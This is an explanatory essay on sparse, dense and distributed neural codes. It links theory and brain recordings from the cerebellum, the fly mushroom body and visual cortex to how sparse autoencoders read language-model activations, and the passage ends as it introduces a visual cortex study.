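# What sparse autoencoders miss when part of a model's representation is dense

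## Sparse codes, dense codes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to read the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a stretch of DNA, so that people can read the list of active entries to see what the model is computing. Safety researchers have used such lists in alignment audits, which check a model for hidden or unintended behaviour.

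Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few of the things a model can represent are present at any one time. Neuroscientists have long debated a similar idea about brains, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field.

### Local, sparse and dense codes

A neural code is the rule that links each item (a face, a smell, a word) to a pattern of activity across a population of neurons. Suppose each neuron is either on or off. The average fraction of neurons that are on at once is the coding level, which Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, calls the activity ratio. It is lowest in a local code, where each item has its own neuron. Földiák's example is a computer keyboard, with one key per letter. In a dense code, such as the binary code ASCII that computers use to store characters, about half the units are on for any given item. A sparse code lies in between,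 with each item switching on its own small subset of neurons. These subsets can overlap. The scale stops at a half because swapping on and off turns any code with more than half its units on into one with fewer than half on, without losing information (Foldiak and Endres, 2008, *Sparse coding*).

The choice of code greatly affects capacity. A hundred neurons can represent 100 items in a local code, about 75 million if exactly five neurons are on for each item, and 2<sup>100</sup> (roughly 10<sup>30</sup>) if any pattern is allowed. But in a dense code, where every neuron takes part in representing everything, the representations interfere with one another. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019) calls this interference cross talk.

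The coding level is an average, and it can hide a good deal. Here are five neurons responding to four stimuli, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Neurons on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Stimulus 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Stimulus 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Stimulus 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Stimuli that switch it on | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | |

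Each row of the grid shows population sparseness, or how many neurons respond to one stimulus, and each column shows lifetime sparseness, or how many stimuli one neuron responds to. Both average 40%. For on/off units the two averages must be equal, because each is the fraction of ones in the grid. You can't tell from the average that neuron A is always on.

Real neurons fire at graded rates, so experimenters often use a graded measure instead. For $n$ responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$ it is

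$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum r_i\right)^2 \big/ \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum r_i^2\right)}{1 - 1/n}.$$

The measure can be applied to one neuron's responses to many stimuli (lifetime sparseness) or to many neurons' responses to one stimulus (population sparseness). *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, a paper on a motion-sensitive area of the brain, puts a dense code, in which every neuron is always active, at 0 and a local code at 1. In the grid above, neuron A scores 0 and the other four score 1, for a mean lifetime sparseness of 0.8, while every stimulus has a population sparseness of 0.75. The two averages no longer match on this measure, so one can't be used in place of the other.

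### Activations, superposition and the choice of axes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) assumes that each feature, a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. The activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are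 dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, because an active feature also registers faintly as every other feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to its own. If few features are active at once, the interference stays small, and a simple nonlinear step can filter most of it out.

Elhage and colleagues showed this with a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network represented only the two most important features, each on its own axis, when the features were dense, but stored more than two when they were sparse. In a version with twenty features and five dimensions, as the features became sparser, the extra ones were first stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions along the same line, and then in more complicated arrangements.

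A space can hold more features when each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues borrow a bound from compressed sensing, the study of when a sparse vector can be recovered from a few measurements. If each of $n$ features is active with probability $p$, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to $n\,p\log(1/p)$. By that formula, the upper limit on how many features a given space can hold is about 33 times higher when each is active on one token in a thousand than when each is active on one in ten. For dense features, *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) puts the limit at one feature per neuron. The theory of superposition therefore allows for signals that are always on, but they take up more of the space than rare ones. If a model needs some quantity on every token, training should tend to give it a direction mostly to itself and pack the rare features into the remaining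 space.

Whether a code counts as sparse also depends on the axes along which we measure it. Suppose four neurons represent four features with directions (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and only one feature is active at a time. Every neuron is then active on every input, so the code is fully dense when measured neuron by neuron, but it is local when measured along the feature directions. It involves no superposition, because four perpendicular features fit into four dimensions. Foldiak and Endres note that any invertible linear transform of a code preserves what a linear readout can extract from it, but may greatly change its measured sparseness.

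In some parts of a network, individual neurons are a natural choice of axes because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Word embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents its tokens, lack one: an engineer could apply a random invertible transform to them, undo it in the weights that follow, and have the same model with different coordinates. To a first approximation, the same is true of the residual stream, so researchers look for meaningful directions in it rather than reading off its coordinates. But a better choice of axes helps only if some directions are inactive on most tokens. If a quantity takes a different nonzero value on nearly every token, the direction that carries it will be active on nearly every token too.

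### Three meanings of "dense"

Much confusion comes from using one word for three properties that can occur separately.

A representation can be dense in the sense that it is spread over many neurons and still be very sparse in the sense that it is rarely active. A code spread over many neurons is usually called distributed: each item involves many units, and each unit takes part in many items. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. The SAE trained on it contained an entry for Arabic script whose direction had sizeable weights on 27 of the neurons, and the best-matching neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active, so the entry was active on at most about 0.16% of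 all tokens.

A signal can also be dense in the sense that it is active on most inputs, however many neurons carry it. Neuron A in the grid is dense in this way. Work on SAEs nearly always uses the word in this sense. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

Finally, denser codes tend to be lower-dimensional, meaning that the population's activity varies along fewer independent directions, although people sometimes take "dense" to mean "high-dimensional". A signal that is always on may occupy just one dimension. In *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023) found that lowering the coding level in their model of the cerebellum raises the dimension of the representation, because the sets of neurons that respond to different inputs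 overlap less.

### From images to language models

The mathematics behind SAEs began as a theory of vision. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field modelled a small image as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are elementary patterns of light and dark:

$$I(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b(x,y)\,h_b.$$

The patterns $w_b$ are the same for all images, while the coefficients $h_b$ differ from image to image. Their algorithm searched for patterns that would rebuild natural images accurately while keeping most of the coefficients near zero. These patterns looked like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the patches of oriented light and dark to which those neurons respond. The set that best matched the cells was overcomplete, meaning it had more patterns than the images had effective dimensions. Beyeler and colleagues caution that sparse coding is a theory of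 how to describe data efficiently, and that a brain area with little activity does not necessarily implement it. The same caution applies to language models. A successful sparse description also does not prove that the underlying activity is sparse.

Olshausen and Field treated neurons as the sparse description of an image. Interpretability researchers instead treat the activity of a language model's neurons as data in which features are mixed together, and try to recover a sparse description from it. Elhage and colleagues proposed sparse coding as a natural way to undo superposition. Soon afterwards Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, had preliminary success with an SAE on toy data in which they had planted the features.

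Bricken and colleagues then applied the method to a real, though tiny, language model. After trying several classic sparse-coding algorithms, they chose the SAE partly because it scales to huge datasets (they used 8 billion activations). They also wanted a weak algorithm, because a more powerful one might find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has about the same computing power as one of the model's own layers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, later trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4.

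The original grounds for assuming sparsity were weaker than this progress might suggest. Bricken and colleagues cite a long-standing hypothesis that many of the hidden causes behind natural data are sparse. They also cite the few features that researchers had already found in language models, which seemed to be very sparse. That sample was probably biased toward sparse features, because a feature that activates only on Arabic text is much easier to notice than one that is present at some strength everywhere.

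### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of numbers $\mathbf{f}$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the activation:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

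Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is a latent. The encoder computes a score for each latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero. Each latent has a direction in activation space, given by one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by the latents' values. The decoder also adds a fixed bias vector, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, on every token. This bias can absorb a constant background, but not the variation in a signal that is always present and changes from token to token.

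The original training objective has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1.$$

One term of the loss measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the output fails to reproduce. The other is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, weighted by $\lambda$. In this version $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. The L1 penalty discourages latents from being active, but because it grows with a latent's value, it also makes every active latent too small. For example, if a single latent with a direction of length one should have the value $a$, the loss is lowest at $a - \lambda/2$.

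Two later designs avoid this shrinkage. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$, leaves scores above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Its penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, whatever the latent's value. This penalty provides no gradient for training the thresholds, so *Jumping Ahead* estimates one from the scores close to a threshold.

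Researchers judge the result by a few standard metrics, including L0, the average number of latents active per token, and the fraction of variance unexplained. The latter is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the mean. Neither measures whether a dictionary is meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with just one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation.

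The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and the densities of all the latents add up to L0, the average number of active latents per token. A few high-density latents can therefore account for a noticeable share of L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with about 131,000 of them were active on more than 10% of tokens. That is at most 78 latents, but 78 such latents would add at least 7.8 to L0. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained some of their SAEs with only 32 active latents per token.

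A model seems to need some quantities at every token. Sun and colleagues give the example of position in the sentence, which a model has to track to predict a full stop. If some of what a model computes is always active, how does a sparse autoencoder handle it, given that it assumes few features are active at once?

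## When theory favours a sparse code and when a dense one

Dictionary methods such as SAEs are most likely to succeed if networks benefit from keeping most of their features inactive. Neuroscientists have proposed several such benefits for brains. They have also found drawbacks, and the best level of sparsity depends on what the network has to learn.

### Overlap, readout and energy

If exactly five of 100 on/off neurons are on for each item, there are about 75 million possible patterns. If exactly 50 are on, there are about 10<sup>29</sup>, which is more than most tasks need. Foldiak and Endres estimate that about 40 neurons with a dense code are enough to give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern.

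The extra capacity of a dense code comes with more overlap between patterns. Suppose each item switches on $k$ random neurons out of $N$. Each neuron in one pattern has a $k/N$ chance of belonging to a second pattern, so two patterns share $k^2/N$ neurons on average. With $N = 100$ and $k = 5$, the average is 0.25, and about 77% of pairs share no neurons. With $k = 50$, the average is 25, and nearly all pairs share between 20 and 30.

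Overlap matters because what an animal learns about one item can affect how it responds to others. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) describes how this works in fruit flies. When an odour comes with a reward or a punishment, some output connections of the neurons that respond to it weaken. A new odour that activates some of the same neurons also uses the weakened connections, so it may trigger the behaviour that the fly learned for the old one. If our 100 neurons learned this way, ten memories would weaken the outputs of about 40% of them under the sparse code and 99.9% under the dense one. If each connection could only be weak or strong, the dense code would then leave almost nothing to distinguish the trained items from new ones.

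This argument depends on how the connections learn. Suppose instead that they take graded values and a readout adds up the connections of whichever neurons are on. After one memory is stored, the readout gives 50 for the learned dense pattern and about 25 for any other. A fixed threshold can remove that background, but not the random variation around it, which has a standard deviation of about 2.5, or 10% of the gap between the two responses. For the sparse code, the standard deviation is about 0.48 and the gap is 4.75, which is also 10%. A readout that can subtract a constant background therefore gains little from sparseness in this example.

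Sparse codes are also easier to read. Foldiak and Endres point out that a dense pattern identifies an item only as a whole, so a downstream neuron has to read the entire population, but a single neuron can take no more than a few thousand inputs. Two dense patterns are also hard to separate when they are present at once. With a sparse code, more of the possible mappings from patterns to outputs are linearly separable, meaning that one weighted sum and a threshold can compute them.

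Then there is energy. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, showed that the codes with the largest capacity are generally not the best once energy counts, and that costlier activity calls for lower firing rates. A simple case shows why. A neuron that is on with probability $p$ conveys at most $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits, which peaks at one bit when $p = 1/2$. If being on costs $r$ times as much energy as being off, the neuron conveys the most bits per unit of energy when

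$$p = (1-p)^r.$$

The best probability $p$ of a neuron being on is a half if the on and off states use the same energy, about 0.17 if being on uses ten times as much, and about 0.03 if it uses a hundred times as much. This calculation assumes that neurons are noiseless and independent, and that energy is the resource the brain has to conserve.

The energy argument is weak for language models, because ordinary hardware does the same multiplications whether or not an activation is zero. But other pressures also favour sparseness. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues) found that networks trained to handle random noise develop neurons that fire sparsely and specialise in the features that vary most in the data.

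### Pattern separation and its costs

The layout of some brain circuits is well suited to turning a dense code into a sparse one. In the cerebellum, inputs called mossy fibres connect to a far larger number of granule cells, which converge on Purkinje cells. Xie and colleagues report that about 7,000 mossy fibres and 200,000 granule cells lie upstream of a single Purkinje cell in the cat. David Marr (1969) and James Albus (1971) proposed that this expansion separates patterns by making similar inputs activate different sets of granule cells, so that the Purkinje cell can learn a different response to each.

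For example, suppose a granule cell has four mossy fibre inputs, the typical number, and switches on only if all four are active. Suppose also that two input patterns each activate half the fibres and share 80% of their active fibres. The cell has a 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%, chance of responding to the first pattern. If it does, it has a 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%, chance of also responding to the second. The granule cells' code is therefore much sparser than the input, with about 6% of cells active instead of 50% of fibres, and the overlap has fallen from 80% to 41%.

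The overlap also falls to 41% if the two patterns are noisy versions of the same stimulus, which the animal should treat alike. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, studied inputs that form clusters, each made up of noisy versions of one stimulus. They found that random expansion amplifies the noise, and more so as the code becomes sparser. If the input layer has few dimensions, different stimuli also keep some of their overlap, which limits the benefit of expansion. Both problems shrink if the connections reflect the clusters in the input instead of being random. A highly sparse code then makes classification easier, so the case for very sparse codes is strongest in circuits wired this way.

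In the extreme case, a local code, each odour has its own cell. This would limit the fruit fly to about 2,000 odours, one for each of its Kenyon cells (the mushroom body's counterpart of granule cells). Parnas and colleagues add that the fly would miss an odour whenever its one cell failed to respond. Using a few cells per odour solves this second problem. If each cell independently fails 20% of the time, five cells all fail together only about three times in 10,000.

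Sparse codes also need many neurons. If only five can be on at a time, a population needs about 2.7 million neurons to have as many possible patterns as 100 neurons that can be on or off in any combination. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) shows a benefit of this kind of expansion. It considers a code that projects the input at random into a much larger space and keeps only the $k$ largest values. A linear readout of this code can approximate any continuous function of the input if the larger space has enough dimensions.

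Finally, sparse codes can generalise poorly. When two similar items share no neurons, what the animal learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) examines this problem in a model of randomly connected neurons. The model has to respond differently to similar inputs (discrimination) and consistently to noisy versions of the same input (generalisation). Lowering the coding level improves discrimination but worsens generalisation. The best level depended on the task, but it was close to 0.1 in the realistic cases analysed.

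### Mixed selectivity

The neurons in that model respond to combinations of features. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to one feature, such as red, whatever the object's shape. A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity might respond only to red squares. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that such neurons produce high-dimensional codes, from which a simple linear readout can generate a huge number of different responses.

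Suppose an animal should respond to red squares and blue triangles, but not to red triangles or blue squares. If it has four pure neurons, for red, blue, square and triangle, a linear readout gives each one a weight and responds when the weights of the active neurons add up to more than a threshold. The sums for red squares and blue triangles must both be above the threshold, and the sums for red triangles and blue squares must both be below it. But both pairs of sums have the same total, the sum of all four weights, so no choice of weights works. With four mixed neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape, the readout works if the neurons for red squares and blue triangles have high weights and the other two have low ones.

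Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, worked out how much mixing helps against noise. Their stimuli have $K$ features, each with $n$ possible values. In a code of order $O$, every neuron responds to one combination of values for $O$ of the features, and there is a neuron for every such combination. The code then has $\binom{K}{O}n^O$ neurons, of which $\binom{K}{O}$ are active for any stimulus, so its coding level is $n^{-O}$. To measure reliability, they take the squared distance between the two most similar activity patterns and divide it by the energy used, which here equals the number of active neurons. The result is $2O/K$. With six features of ten values each, this gives:

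| Order of the code | Neurons | Active neurons | Coding level | Squared distance per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 15 | 1% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 6 (fully mixed) | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | 2 |

More mixing makes the code more reliable for the same energy, but it requires many more neurons. These figures hold if the noise in each neuron is independent and Gaussian and the decoder is optimal.

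It would be natural to credit the sparseness for this, but Johnston and colleagues show that the higher dimension is what matters. If we rotate the fully mixed code so that almost every neuron changes its firing for every stimulus, all the distances between patterns stay the same, and so does the energy by their measure. The rotated code is dense neuron by neuron, and just as resistant to noise. (They do expect that a brain would find it harder to implement.)

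The trade-off with generalisation is also greatest in the fully mixed code, where two stimuli that differ in one feature are as far apart as two that differ in all six. Training a readout on one stimulus therefore does not help it generalise to similar ones. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* contrasts the same two extremes: random mixed selectivity gives a high-dimensional code that discriminates well but generalises poorly, while a low-dimensional code with minimal selectivity does the reverse.

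### Smooth tasks and denser codes

The classic theories of the cerebellum dealt with tasks in which a network attaches arbitrary labels to unrelated inputs. Xie and colleagues studied tasks in which the output should vary smoothly with the input, as when the cerebellum predicts where a moving arm will be.

In their model, a small number $D$ of task variables, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, drives a much larger layer of $M$ neurons:

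$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}(J\mathbf{x} - \theta).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds the task variables, $J$ is a matrix of random weights, and $\theta$ is a threshold shared by all the neurons. Raising the threshold lowers the coding level. A readout computes a weighted sum of $\mathbf{h}$. Only the readout's weights are trained, by least squares on a set of examples.

Xie and colleagues tested this model on two families of tasks. In random categorisation, the model learns to sort random input patterns into two randomly assigned categories. It is then tested on noisy copies of those patterns. Their main simulations used 50 task variables and up to about a thousand patterns. In the other family, the target is a continuous function of the input, and a length scale sets how far the input has to move before the output changes much. For example, the model is trained on 30 random points on a sphere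 and then predicts the output at new points.

For random categorisation, the best coding level stayed below 0.1 regardless of the number of patterns, the noise level or the number of task variables. For continuous functions, it depended on the length scale and was much higher when the function varied slowly. The difference was greatest when training examples were scarce.

The explanation lies in how much the patterns for different inputs overlap. Xie and colleagues measure this with the kernel,

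$$K(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') = \frac{1}{M}\,\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x}').$$

The kernel also determines how the readout generalises. *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression* (Dorrell and Latham, 2026) gives the simplest case, a readout trained on a single input $\mathbf{x}_1$ with output $z_1$. Its prediction for any other input $\mathbf{x}$ is $z_1 K(\mathbf{x}_1,\mathbf{x})/K(\mathbf{x}_1,\mathbf{x}_1)$, so the training example affects each prediction in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs.

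Suppose there are three task variables, the inputs lie on a sphere, and the neurons' weight vectors have equal lengths and point evenly in all directions. Each input activates the neurons whose weight vectors are within a certain angle of it. At a coding level of 0.01, that angle is about 11°, so inputs more than 23° apart activate no neurons in common. With 30 random training examples, about 30% of the sphere then shares no active neurons with any example, and the readout can only output zero there. At a coding level of 0.1, inputs up to 74° apart share active neurons, and almost certainly every point on the sphere shares some with at least one example. This wider overlap helps if nearby inputs have similar outputs, but it hurts in random categorisation, where one pattern's label is no guide to another's.

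Xie and colleagues make this precise by splitting the kernel into components of different frequencies:

$$K(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') = \sum_\alpha \lambda_\alpha\,\psi_\alpha(\mathbf{x})\,\psi_\alpha(\mathbf{x}').$$

On a sphere, the functions $\psi_\alpha$ are spherical harmonics, which are waves over the surface. Low-frequency waves vary slowly with the input and high-frequency ones vary quickly. The eigenvalue $\lambda_\alpha$ measures how strongly the population represents each wave. If the target function contains wave $\alpha$ with coefficient $c_\alpha$, the expected error on new inputs is

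$$\text{Error} = C_1 \sum_\alpha \left(\frac{c_\alpha}{C_2 + \lambda_\alpha}\right)^2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the same for every wave. Waves with large eigenvalues therefore contribute little error. If $C_2$ is 0.1, for example, a wave with an eigenvalue of 0.1 contributes 25 times as much error as an equally large one with an eigenvalue of 0.9.

Raising the coding level increases the low-frequency eigenvalues relative to the high-frequency ones. A smooth target consists mostly of low-frequency waves, so a denser code learns it better. In random categorisation, most of the error comes from high-frequency waves, which favours a sparse code. Dimension alone can't explain why the better code depends on the task, because a lower coding level gives a higher dimension for any task.

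The pattern held in models of particular behaviours. A network that predicted the hand movement of a two-joint arm over the next 0.2 seconds did best at a much higher coding level than a network for random categorisation. A model of odour learning in the fruit fly did best at a coding level below 0.1, consistent with the sparse responses experimenters have recorded from Kenyon cells. Sharp nonlinearities in the output can also make a sparse code good enough. In a model of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady as the head turns, performance was high across a range of coding levels.

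The theory assumes an infinitely wide expansion layer, inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. It also assumes random connections, though the results hardly changed when Xie and colleagues gave each neuron only four excitatory inputs. The biggest difference from language models is that only the readout is trained. Training a language model adjusts every layer, so the model can develop features that suit its tasks rather than rely on random ones. The theory gives a reason to expect denser codes for smoothly varying quantities, but it can't predict how dense a language model's activity should be.

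A high coding level also does not mean that neurons are always on. Xie and colleagues focus on levels below 0.5, at which the average neuron is off for more than half of the inputs. The low-frequency waves more closely resemble the dense signals that cause problems for SAEs. If a population strongly represents a slowly varying quantity such as a joint angle, the direction that carries it will be active on nearly every input, even if each neuron is often silent.

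### Balancing information and energy

A further question about the eigenvalues is how strongly a population should represent each frequency when activity uses energy. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* (Tatsukawa and Teramae, 2025) starts from recordings of visual cortex in which the variance along the $n$th principal component (the direction with the $n$th most variation) falls roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is small, activity is spread over many dimensions, in line with efficient coding theories. Concentrating activity in a few dimensions, with a larger $\alpha$, should make the code more robust to noise.

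In the simplest version of their model, the population represents a single angle $\theta$, such as the orientation of a line. For each frequency $n$ there are two neurons, with average responses $n^{-\alpha/2}\cos n\theta$ and $n^{-\alpha/2}\sin n\theta$. Noise of strength $\sigma_1$ disturbs the input and noise of strength $\sigma_0$ disturbs each neuron. Tatsukawa and Teramae measure the quality of the code by its Fisher information, whose inverse is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of the angle can have. For small noise and many neurons, it is

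$$I = \frac{S}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2 S}, \qquad S = \sum_{n} n^{2-\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 3 or less, the sum $S$ grows without limit as neurons are added, and the information reaches $1/\sigma_1^2$, so only the input noise limits the estimate. With both noise strengths at 0.01, the information is 10,000 for any $\alpha$ up to 3, but about 6,200 at $\alpha = 4$ and 5,500 at $\alpha = 5$.

This curve is flat below the critical value of 3, even though tiny changes in the angle there produce very different activity, which earlier researchers had expected to damage the code. Tatsukawa and Teramae found that a good decoder can still rely on the low-frequency neurons, which remain intact. When they removed neurons from the highest frequency downwards, accuracy hardly changed until only a few were left, but it fell much sooner when they started from the lowest.

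Lowering $\alpha$ below 3 therefore adds no information, but it uses more energy. If the energy cost is the total mean squared activity, $\sum_n n^{-\alpha}$, lowering $\alpha$ from 3 to 2 raises it from about 1.20 to 1.64. The best value is therefore exactly 3, as long as energy has a small enough weight. For an input with $D$ dimensions, the best value is $1 + 2/D$, which approaches 1 for complex inputs such as natural images.

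Tatsukawa and Teramae assume a power law from the start, so their result shows which exponent is best but doesn't explain why the brain should use a power law. They also assume small noise and wave-shaped responses, and real neurons may have neither. For a one-dimensional input at the best exponent, the two lowest-frequency neurons account for about 83% of the variance in the average responses, and both respond to nearly every angle. But rotating the code changes neither its information nor its energy use, so the model doesn't determine whether individual neurons should be sparse or dense.

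## What recordings from brains show

The mushroom body of the fruit fly and the cerebellum both spread their inputs over a much larger layer of cells. In the classical theory of Marr and Albus, activity in that layer should be sparse. Recordings from flies match this prediction, but many from the cerebellum do not.

### Two similar circuits

In the fly, projection neurons carry information about odours to the Kenyon cells. Parnas and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which odours activated 59% of the projection neurons on average but only 6% of the Kenyon cells. Typically, about 5–10% of Kenyon cells respond reliably to a given odour, and about 20% respond unreliably. Few respond because Kenyon cells have high thresholds, so several of their inputs must be active at once before they fire, and because an inhibitory neuron called APL suppresses their activity.

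Flies seem to need this sparseness. When researchers removed APL's inhibition of the Kenyon cells, the cells' responses became less sparse and the flies got worse at learning to tell similar odours apart. Giving each Kenyon cell more inputs also made the cells more active and the flies worse at telling odours apart.

Theorists guessed that as few as 1% of the cerebellum's granule cells might be active at a time. This was hard to check because the cells are so tightly packed that it is hard to tell from an electrode outside them which one fired. Two-photon calcium imaging let researchers follow many of them at once. The cells contain an indicator that glows more brightly when calcium enters, which happens when a cell fires.

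In *Cerebellar granule cells acquire a widespread predictive feedback signal during motor learning*, Giovannucci, Badura and colleagues (2017) used this method on six mice that were learning to blink before a puff of air reached the eye. A flash of light or a weak puff to the whiskers warned them that it was coming. By the end of training, the mice blinked in advance on 73% of trials. Of the imaged granule cells, 64% carried a signal that tracked the learned blink from trial to trial. In the cells that tracked it best, the signal began 68 milliseconds before the eyelid started to close, so it can't have been only sensory feedback from the movement.

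The software identified only about 31% of the granule cells in view. Even if none of the others carried the signal, about a fifth of all the cells did, which is far more than 1%. The cells were also highly redundant. The information they carried individually added up to a median of 12 times the information in the whole imaged population. Marr and Albus had expected granule cells to be uncorrelated as well as rarely active.

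Recordings from zebrafish larvae showed similar results. Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, imaged 543 granule cells in six larvae whose eyes were following moving bars. A model based on the speed and direction of the bars closely fitted the activity of about a third of the cells. Many of these cells changed their activity in the same way whichever direction the bars moved, and in about a quarter of those with clear responses the largest change was a decrease. *Comparing the Representation of a Simple Visual Stimulus across the Cerebellar Network* also reports that granule cells in zebrafish larvae have tonic, graded responses, meaning that they stay active during a stimulus, at varying strengths.

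Sustained activity can also represent something other than a stimulus or a movement. In *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards*, Filio, Otchere and colleagues (2026) trained mice to make a pushing movement for a reward of dopamine delivered into the brain, so the mice had nothing to eat or drink. Many granule cells stayed active until the dopamine arrived, and their activity lengthened to match the delay, whether that was one or two seconds.

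These results fit the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which smooth tasks such as controlling movement favour denser codes. But some recordings support the classical view. In *Local synaptic inhibition mediates cerebellar granule cell pattern separation*, Fleming, Field and colleagues (2024) imaged granule cells in awake mice that heard tones or felt gentle puffs of air on the face. They discarded trials in which the mouse moved its body. On average, a given tone activated about 5.2% of the granule cells in view and a given puff about 1.1%. When they blocked inhibition onto the granule cells, these shares rose to 13.1% and 7.7%, so many silent cells had been receiving input too weak to overcome the inhibition. Blocking it also increased the overlap between the cells that responded to different stimuli, and the mice performed worse on a learned behaviour that depends on the cerebellum.

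Electrode recordings have not settled whether cerebellar granule cells fire sparsely. *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* describes recordings from inside single cells in awake mice, a method that leaves no doubt about which cell is firing. At rest, the cells fired at very low rates. However, *Spatiotemporal network coding of physiological mossy fiber inputs* cites work on decerebrate cats, in which surgery has removed the influence of the cerebrum. Their granule cells were active at rest and fired many spikes in rapid succession when the experimenters stimulated the body.

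One possible explanation is that the experiments differed in how much the animals were doing. Hull (2020) points out in *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* that dense responses have mostly come from complex behaviours, in which the animal probably represents many things at once. If each of these activates a small share of the cells, together they can activate a large share. This only partly explains the blinking experiment, where most of the cells tracked the same learned response. But that response included movements of the snout and whiskers, so different cells may have tracked different parts of it.

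Neural activity can be sparse even during complex behaviour. In *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration*, Diamantaki, Frey and colleagues (2016) recorded from granule cells, the main cells of the dentate gyrus, which is part of the brain's memory system. The vast majority were silent while rats explored freely.

Hull adds that a circuit can separate patterns without a sparse code, as long as it expands its inputs and makes them less correlated. The redundancy Giovannucci and colleagues found suggests that the granule cells in their mice did little to make the inputs less correlated.

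### Sparse and "pseudosparse" responses in visual cortex

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports that only some neurons in visual cortex fit the traditional account, in which a neuron is nearly silent until its preferred pattern appears. The researchers recorded 453 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques and 394 in V4, an intermediate visual area, while the animals looked at thousands of natural images.

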